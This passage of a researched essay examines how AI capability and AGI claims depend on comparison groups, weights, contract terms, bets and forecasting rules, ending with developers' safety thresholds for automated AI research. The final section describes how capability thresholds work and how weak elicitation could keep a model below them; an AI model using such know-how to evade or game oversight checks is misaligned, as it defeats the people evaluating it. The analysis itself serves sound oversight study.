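The horizon varies most with the comparison group and the required reliability. In the worked example, the model has a horizon of two hours at 50% success, based on contractors' times. At 80% success, the horizon falls to 24 minutes. If maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, the 80% horizon is only one to five minutes when based on maintainers' times. A company that could choose among these figures could advertise the same model as capable of two hours' work or of less than five minutes' work. METR prevents developers from choosing by using one kind of worker and publishing the horizon at both levels of reliability.

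OpenAI has the most room to influence the results in GDPval because, as the benchmark's developer, it controls every step, from how tasks are worded to how ties are counted. Developers can also use the 220 public tasks as practice material. OpenAI published wins, ties and losses separately for GPT-5.2, which removes the ambiguity about ties at no extra expense. An independent body that hired the graders and ran every company's model with equal care would solve more of the problem, but it would be expensive.

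AI developers don't choose the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and most of the projects are private. But a developer can still decide which model to enter, how much computing to give it and whether to publish the score. Anthropic's score of 41.3% is for a stated level of effort, and a fair comparison would also list the cost of each project, as ARC Prize does for its games.

METR's task suite used to protect its evaluations from this kind of selection because METR gave every model the same tests, whether or not the results suited the developer. As those tests ran out in 2026, METR relied more on scores supplied by companies. A weakness is harder to hide across 212 benchmarks than across five, but it also matters who chose the benchmarks and when. If METR set the list before a developer saw its new model's results, the developer could no longer leave out the bad ones unnoticed.

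## AGI defined by human percentiles and ability tests

Time horizons and freelance projects cover particular kinds of work. A claim of AGI is broader, since it means that a system matches people on most mental tasks. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to make such claims measurable. Some set a percentile of human performance that a system must reach, and others list the abilities it must have and test each one.

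### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an early scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system's performance against people's, and separately record whether the system is narrow (built for a clearly defined task) or general (able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones).

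| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
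| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier definitions meant.

The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. Evaluators would compare a machine's written English, for example, only with that of literate, fluent people. This makes the standard higher than it sounds. If one adult in 20 can program, a machine that matches the median programmer outperforms 97.5% of all adults. Few people, if any, would qualify as a Competent AGI, because hardly anyone is as good as the median accountant, translator and chemist all at once.

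The researchers did not always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled people. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing.

They also left open how many tasks a general system must master, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too. They proposed no benchmark, but wanted one that testers would keep adding tasks to. A company that announces a Competent AGI can therefore choose the tasks, the share its system must pass and the people who count as skilled. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing systems into narrow and general, because generality is a matter of degree. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has graded levels of generality.

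### One bar exam score, four percentiles

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400, but OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles.

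Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart of results from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than July candidates. He then worked out what GPT-4's percentile would be among other groups of test-takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
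|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume a normal distribution of scores, and Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the candidates who passed. GPT-4's percentile drops between those rows because the last row excludes candidates who failed. By his estimate, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So of every 69 candidates who pass, 31 score below GPT-4, or 45%.

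On Morris and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 would be on the edge of Expert compared with February candidates, Competent compared with first-timers, and just short of Competent compared with those who passed. Any of these groups could reasonably count as "skilled adults".

The score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare prompt and 79.5% with worked examples and more careful instructions, which moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile among candidates who passed. The essay marks are even less certain, because the lawyers who graded them did not report using a formal rubric or having any training as bar examiners.

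The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez did not dispute that GPT-4 had passed, since its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark. The pass may be the more meaningful result, because candidates have little professional reason to aim above the pass mark.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The definition is meant to cover human cognition as a whole, but not physical skills. Its ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now draw on this theory. Each ability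 is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
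| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The test has no fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Anyone can grade a model by hand from the task descriptions, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. A generous grader could therefore give a model too high a score.

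The "well-educated adult" is more of an ideal than a measured baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* later criticized existing measures, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

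The total also depends on the weights. If it excluded general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-5 would score 40%. If it instead excluded memory storage and speed, GPT-5 would score 68%. Psychologists developed the underlying theory to study people, not to make AI look good or bad. But AI researchers later chose the tests and weights, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rightly treats those choices as discretionary and in need of disclosure.

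### How an average hides a zero

Adding up ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited because it cannot store any new memories. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Two other ways of combining the ten scores, the minimum and the geometric mean, penalise such a gap. The minimum is the lowest score, and the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of all ten.

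| Scores on ten abilities | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The average is nearly the same for all four systems. The minimum reveals the weak ability but doesn't change when the other nine improve. The geometric mean reflects all ten, but it is oddly sensitive near zero, where raising a single ability from 0% to 1% raises the result from 0% to 63%.

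*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage with one millionth, because a single zero would make the geometric mean 0%. This gives a geometric mean of 16%, but using one thousandth would have given about 31%, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a family of means, from the ordinary average to ones that penalize low scores much more heavily. On that measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

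How strict the formula should be depends on whether a strength can compensate for a weakness. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it very long texts to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. But the memory settings that greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also a workaround. A zero for memory storage may therefore exaggerate the handicap, at least on short tasks.

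### DeepMind's percentile profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, lists ten faculties but does not combine them into a total score. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on the 2023 levels.

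DeepMind's list of ten faculties also comes from research on human cognition, but it differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while DeepMind's researchers measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. DeepMind lists social cognition as its own faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several abilities. Their most direct test of these skills, working out what other people believe, is worth 2 points out of 100.

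DeepMind proposes giving the same secret tests to an AI system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. An independent body would audit the tests and the results. Evaluators would then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

This comparison group is less demanding than the "skilled adults" used in 2023. Most people with a high-school diploma know little law, so a system could know more law than 99% of them but less than the median lawyer.

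In another respect, the standard is stricter than it looks, because most people would not meet it. Half the sample will score above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer will do so on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in 11 would.

Equal conditions are also hard to arrange. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. DeepMind's researchers want evaluators to consider this problem test by test, but they generally favor testing a system with its built-in tools and giving the human participants the same tools. A model that consults stored notes could then get credit for its memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a contortion.

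*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives example profiles for three hypothetical systems but does not score any real one. It reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the paper, it also launched a public competition to design tests for five of the abilities.

### From test scores to shares of humanity

Even a representative sample of educated adults leaves out much of the world. Romero and colleagues grade questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them. To estimate that share without testing anyone new, they collected results from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a free set of reasoning tests called ICAR. For each question, they gave a language model the wording, the success rate and a description of the people who had answered it. The model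 then estimated the success rate for all of humanity, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

To check the method, the researchers gave the model the success rate of one subgroup in a dataset, such as younger participants, and had it estimate the rate for everyone who took the test.

| Test | Average error of the estimates | Correlation with the true rates | Correlation without any adjustment |
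|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 percentage points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12–16 percentage points | About 0.5–0.7 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error of the unadjusted figures, from about 7 points. On TIMSS, which covers mathematics and science in dozens of countries, the subgroups' raw success rates tracked the true rates better than the adjusted ones. The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the group whose result the model had to estimate. Extrapolating to people who have never taken any such test is much harder.

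Small errors matter most for the hardest questions. On the base-10 scale, overestimating the share of people who can answer by three percentage points would move a question that one person in 1,000 can answer from level 3 to level 1.5. The typical error may well be smaller for such questions, but a claim that a machine is superhuman would depend on these levels, and there is little human data to check them against.

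Romero and colleagues also found that one step up the scale changed the estimated success rate by different amounts for different abilities. They had a language model rate how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. One step up in the volume of material a question involves cut the estimated share of people who would succeed by a factor of about 32. A step up in knowledge cut it by a factor of about five, and a step up in comprehension hardly changed it. For social understanding, questions rated as harder had higher estimated success rates, probably because there were so few hard ones. The method looks useful for comparing reasoning questions of ordinary difficulty, but it can't yet support a claim that a model outperforms 99.9% of humanity.

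### The case against AGI as a goal

Some critics think AGI is the wrong goal, so better tests would not satisfy them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that intelligence, like health or well-being, cannot be defined without some view of what is desirable. People who disagree about what AGI means often want different things from technology, and a purely technical definition hides that disagreement. Generality also depends on values, because there are many kinds and someone has to decide which are worth having.

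The two lists of ten support this argument. No statistical analysis can show that speed deserves as much weight as reasoning, or that social understanding should be a separate faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues include a sample question about who is president of the United States. They acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that other weights could be reasonable.

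Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, and to involve more communities and academic disciplines in choosing them. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They think the term has become so loaded that interested parties can use utopian or dystopian visions of it to demand more power and resources.

Supporters of a measurable definition worry more about vagueness. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master new tasks, so nobody can tell how far away AGI is. Morris and colleagues, who wrote before the critique by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, wanted shared measures to help people compare models, assess risks and give regulators clear criteria. They also rejected a single endpoint and asked for tasks that people value for social or artistic as well as economic reasons.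 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this approach may reduce some of the problems they describe, but still think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones.

Much of the disagreement is about the goal, not the measurements. A developer can publish a model's scores on ten abilities without treating 100% as the goal, and readers with different values can apply their own weights. But someone still has to choose the ten abilities, and readers can't reweight one that was left out.

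The critics' preference for specific measures makes particular sense for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids. A model might acquire either ability while still scoring zero for long-term memory, and people could not detect the danger from its AGI score.

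## AGI defined in contracts, bets and forecasting questions

Researchers lose nothing if other people reject their definition of AGI, but money or reputations have depended on other definitions. From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI, and several public bets and forecasting questions depend on when AI reaches some version of human level. One might expect these definitions to be more precise than academic ones, because someone on the other side has a reason to object to every loophole.

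### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Under the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI systems are highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition than the charter's. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such performance before businesses had put the system to work, and notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

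The companies dealt with the vague wording by naming someone to decide. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's account of its structure, under which "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licences don't cover AGI. Microsoft would keep its access until the board declared AGI, so an early declaration would have let OpenAI withhold its best technology. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computers, so threatening to declare AGI was probably more useful than declaring it. OpenAI executives reportedly came to see the clause as a way to get a better contract, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration.

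An undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies apparently reduced that danger. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of economically valuable work, and notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The condition suited Microsoft, since OpenAI could hardly declare AGI before it could pay Microsoft its full return.

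Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it doesn't measure how general a system is. If several companies built systems that could do most human work, competition might keep all their profits low. A system that wasn't general could reach the figure by selling well. The condition also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so the parties could disagree about forecasts.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, whose board had previously had the final say. According to OpenAI (2025), once the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue-sharing agreement would end and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even for models built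 after AGI. OpenAI still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but both had less at stake than before.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's interests also overlapped. Microsoft now held about 27% of OpenAI, so each dollar of revenue that OpenAI no longer had to share would have cost Microsoft a dollar of income but, on paper, returned about 27 cents through its stake. A declaration of AGI would also have lifted limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI from OpenAI's technology.

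The companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Under the announced terms, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI that came too early, but it could not act until OpenAI made one.

In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. On 27 April they dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI and kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider. The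 timing of an AGI declaration could no longer benefit either company under the contract.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that Brockman named no definition, test or threshold. Under the October 2025 terms, he would have needed to convince a panel. If that panel had applied the charter's wording, Astra's score of about 21% on the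 Remote Labor Index would have counted against the claim, although freelance projects are only a small part of economically valuable work.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's wager

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

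Turing left most details of his test open, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets rules for them. Each bettor appoints one member of a three-person committee, and those two choose the third, or the foundation does if they can't agree. The committee then picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Games in Jones and Bergen's experiments lasted five or 15 minutes. The computer and the people may both invent life stories.

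The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. For example, a computer ranked 3, 2 and 3 has a median of 3, so it would meet this condition against people with medians of 4, 2 and 1. Even a computer that nobody could tell from a person would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time.

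Each session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil doesn't specify whether the computer must pass one, most or all of them. With three trials, a machine with a 30% chance of passing each would have a 66% chance of success if it had to pass one, 22% if it had to pass two, and 3% if it had to pass all three. The committee can settle this in its detailed procedures, and should do so before anyone sees a result. Kurzweil can call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, but the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one.

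When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil did not try to use the weak result to claim he had won his wager. He found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The long interviews the wager required would have made it hard to claim victory anyway.

The final session is less certain to take place. In comments on the prediction market *AGI When?*, one user doubts that anyone will train a model to lie as well as the test requires, and others suggest that one of the two men may concede. Training is probably a smaller obstacle than the user thought, because Jones and Bergen got commercial models to impersonate people with only a prompt. Two hours with a suspicious judge is still a much harder test than theirs. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a pass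 at 85% (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus users earn points for accurate forecasts, so administrators need criteria for when and how to resolve each question. One widely cited question on AGI asks when a single system will do four things, including passing a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A later, stricter question replaces the Loebner standard with a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can also send images and audio. The single-system requirement rules out combining four specialised programs, but forecasters still disagree about how close the tasks come to AGI.

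The silver medal illustrates a risk of relying on an outside institution. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous", and the contest has not taken place since 2019. The AGI question requires only a test of the same type, so it can still be resolved without the contest.

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the question on the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, drafted another on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test and invited comments on the wording. The judges and human participants must be knowledgeable and try to stop the machine from passing. Metaculus (2022) still listed the question as open in October 2025, with an estimated date of May 2029.

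The test conditions are strict, but the pass mark is fairly lenient. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which is one person in a test with five. In such a test, a machine passes if half the judges pick a person as the likeliest impostor, whereas Kapor and Kurzweil require it to match two people out of three.

The question also resolves as soon as a machine passes once, so failed attempts don't count against it. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of spotting the machine. It would pass a test with ten judges about 37% of the time, and have a 90% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. The main safeguard is that Metaculus administrators must decide whether a test was well designed. They could reasonably refuse to accept one success after a string of failures, but the wording doesn't require this.

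### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, spent years looking for someone to bet against him on the future of AI. In 2022 he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet, which Musk did not take up (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

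Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning almost any new video game. Two require expert skill, namely writing legal briefs without inventing cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and to convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages the first six tasks, Brundage needs it to do at least two of the last four to win. Early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

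Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet favours Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. However, both men have promised to donate their money whatever happens, and the result only decides who chooses the charity, so they are risking their reputations more than their money.

A reader objected in the comments that the bet doesn't require repeatable results. A system could produce one brief without invented cases by luck, which would leave the bet "open to cherry picking". The objection is strong for routine work. A system that invents a case in 30% of its briefs has a 70% chance of producing any one brief without an invented case, but less than one chance in 1,000 of producing 20 in a row. The bet also allows about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, enough to write many briefs and pick the best. The objection matters much less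 for scientific discoveries, since one Nobel-calibre discovery is an achievement however many failures came before it.

Some of the tasks already guard against flukes by requiring work done "reliably" or on "arbitrary" examples. Marcus and Brundage later revised the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt criticised it. They limited it to proofs that rely on material in formal libraries, or that need only a little reading beyond it, and required success on 20 papers out of 20. Each paper is now easier, but a system is much less likely to pass by luck, because one that succeeds on 97% of papers would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. A similar rule for the legal briefs would answer the reader's objection.

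For everything else, a panel acceptable to both men has broad discretion. It may count a task as achieved even if nobody has attempted it, provided the panel considers it feasible at modest cost. This avoids penalising AI for a lack of commercial interest in, say, obituaries, but it also lets the judges credit AI with a task it has never performed.

### Do opposed interests protect a definition?

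| | OpenAI–Microsoft clause, October 2025 | Kapor–Kurzweil | Barnett's adversarial test | Marcus–Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria public in advance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but several depend on taste |
| Who gains from a "yes" | Mainly OpenAI | Kurzweil | Forecasters who expected it early | Brundage |
| Who decides | Unnamed experts | Three judges, chosen by a joint committee | Metaculus administrators | A panel both sides accept |
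| Repeated trials | None announced | At least three, with no rule for combining them | Not required | 20 papers for the mathematics task |
| Deadline | None for AGI, though some rights expired in 2030 or 2032 | End of 2029 | None | End of 2027 |

The argument for having opponents agree on a test is that each side will reject one it finds too easy or too hard. This works reasonably well for the bets. Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which made it hard for Marcus to dismiss the tasks as trivial afterwards or for Brundage to call them unfair. But opponents can still overlook the same gap in the terms, as Kapor and Kurzweil seem to have done with the rule for combining trials.

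Microsoft and OpenAI had far more at stake than the bettors, but in seven years they never published a definition precise enough for an outsider to apply. As long as OpenAI's board alone could decide whether AGI had been reached, the conflict of interest gave OpenAI leverage but didn't make the definition clearer. The expert panel was a better arrangement, but it lasted six months and, as far as is publicly known, never judged a system.

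AGI mattered to Microsoft and OpenAI's contract mainly because its arrival would determine when licences and payments changed. Once the companies could agree on fixed dates and amounts, an uncertain trigger was a risk to both of them, and they needed only each other's consent to drop the definition. Kapor and Kurzweil cannot drop the Turing test, since without it they would have nothing to bet on. Their rules also allow a change only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent.

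## Safety thresholds for automated AI research

An AI developer's safety policy, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once did, attaches consequences to a level of ability. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to drop AGI from the contract, but a developer can change its own safety policy without asking another company. The level in a safety policy is called a capability threshold, and the developer promises stronger safeguards or some other action when a model reaches it. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could release a model if it was well short of the existing thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were already in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical",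 it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Both companies have separate thresholds for biological risks, and OpenAI also has one for cyber risks. Automated AI research has its own threshold because a model that speeds up research could lead to every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before anyone has tested for it.

### The incentives reversed

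A company usually gains by announcing that its machine has matched people. But if that result crosses a safety threshold, it can delay a release, require expensive security work and invite outside scrutiny, so the company may prefer to find that its model falls short. It can then reverse the choices that usually favor the machine, for instance by comparing the model with the best experts instead of average ones, or by demanding near-perfect reliability.

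A company can also change how it combines the results. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of matching people on each of five independent tests. It is almost certain to pass at least one, but has only a 33% chance of passing all five. The marketing department could announce human-level performance based on one test, while the safety team reports that the model is below a threshold that requires all five.

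Weak elicitation has a similar effect. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but one who allows ten has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by more than 30 points depending on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning. A company would naturally advertise the higher score, but it might be content never to discover that score in a safety test.

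Developers can elicit a model's abilities poorly without meaning to mislead anyone. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason in writing. The company thought these gaps had probably not hidden much ability. It also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval had made elicitation rushed.

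That month's revision of the policy required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of running a list of tests fixed in advance. This should discourage weak elicitation, since a low score after little effort makes a poor case. But the revision also removed some specific requirements, including one to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries. Anthropic's reason was that specific methods go out of date. That is true, but the new standard is harder to audit than the 1% requirement because the expected effort of an adversary is a matter of opinion.

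### People or a rate of progress

Thresholds for automated research either compare the model with researchers or measure how much faster AI is improving. The entries for Google DeepMind below describe its 2025 policy.

| Policy | Compared with people | Compared with past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation |
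| OpenAI, High | Models help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist" agent | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Models could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |

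A threshold based on comparison with people depends on which people and which tasks the company chooses. A mid-career engineer writes code, but also decides what to build and notices when a result looks wrong. A company that tests only coding may overrate its model, while one that requires everything an engineer does may never find that a model qualifies. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's narrower superhuman abilities.

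A threshold based on the rate of progress does not require choosing which people to compare the AI with. It also depends less on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, because if a company underestimates every model to the same degree, the trend hardly changes. But somebody has to choose the measure of capability, the models to include and the earlier period to compare with.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an example to illustrate what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. This is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

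Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose a project consists of five months of researchers' work and five months of waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI tools make the researchers twice as fast, the project takes seven and a half months instead of ten, so progress is only a third faster. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was of the same quality and no more verbose than before, all his economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if he is right, researchers' output could have doubled well before the rate of progress did, so a threshold based on productivity would have been easier to cross than one based on progress.

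### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times since 2023, and it publishes a log of the changes with its reasons.

| Version | What the threshold described | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model that could replicate and adapt on its own | It needed some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that could significantly advance AI development | Rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate risks |
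| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Readers could have taken the old wording to mean double the productivity |
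| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must be faster than in the past, not just faster than it would be without AI | Steady or slowing progress would not show that AI was starting to improve itself dramatically |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the threshold. The current version uses Anthropic's entire research staff as the human comparison, a far harder standard to meet than one beginner. The company concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it has not added any.

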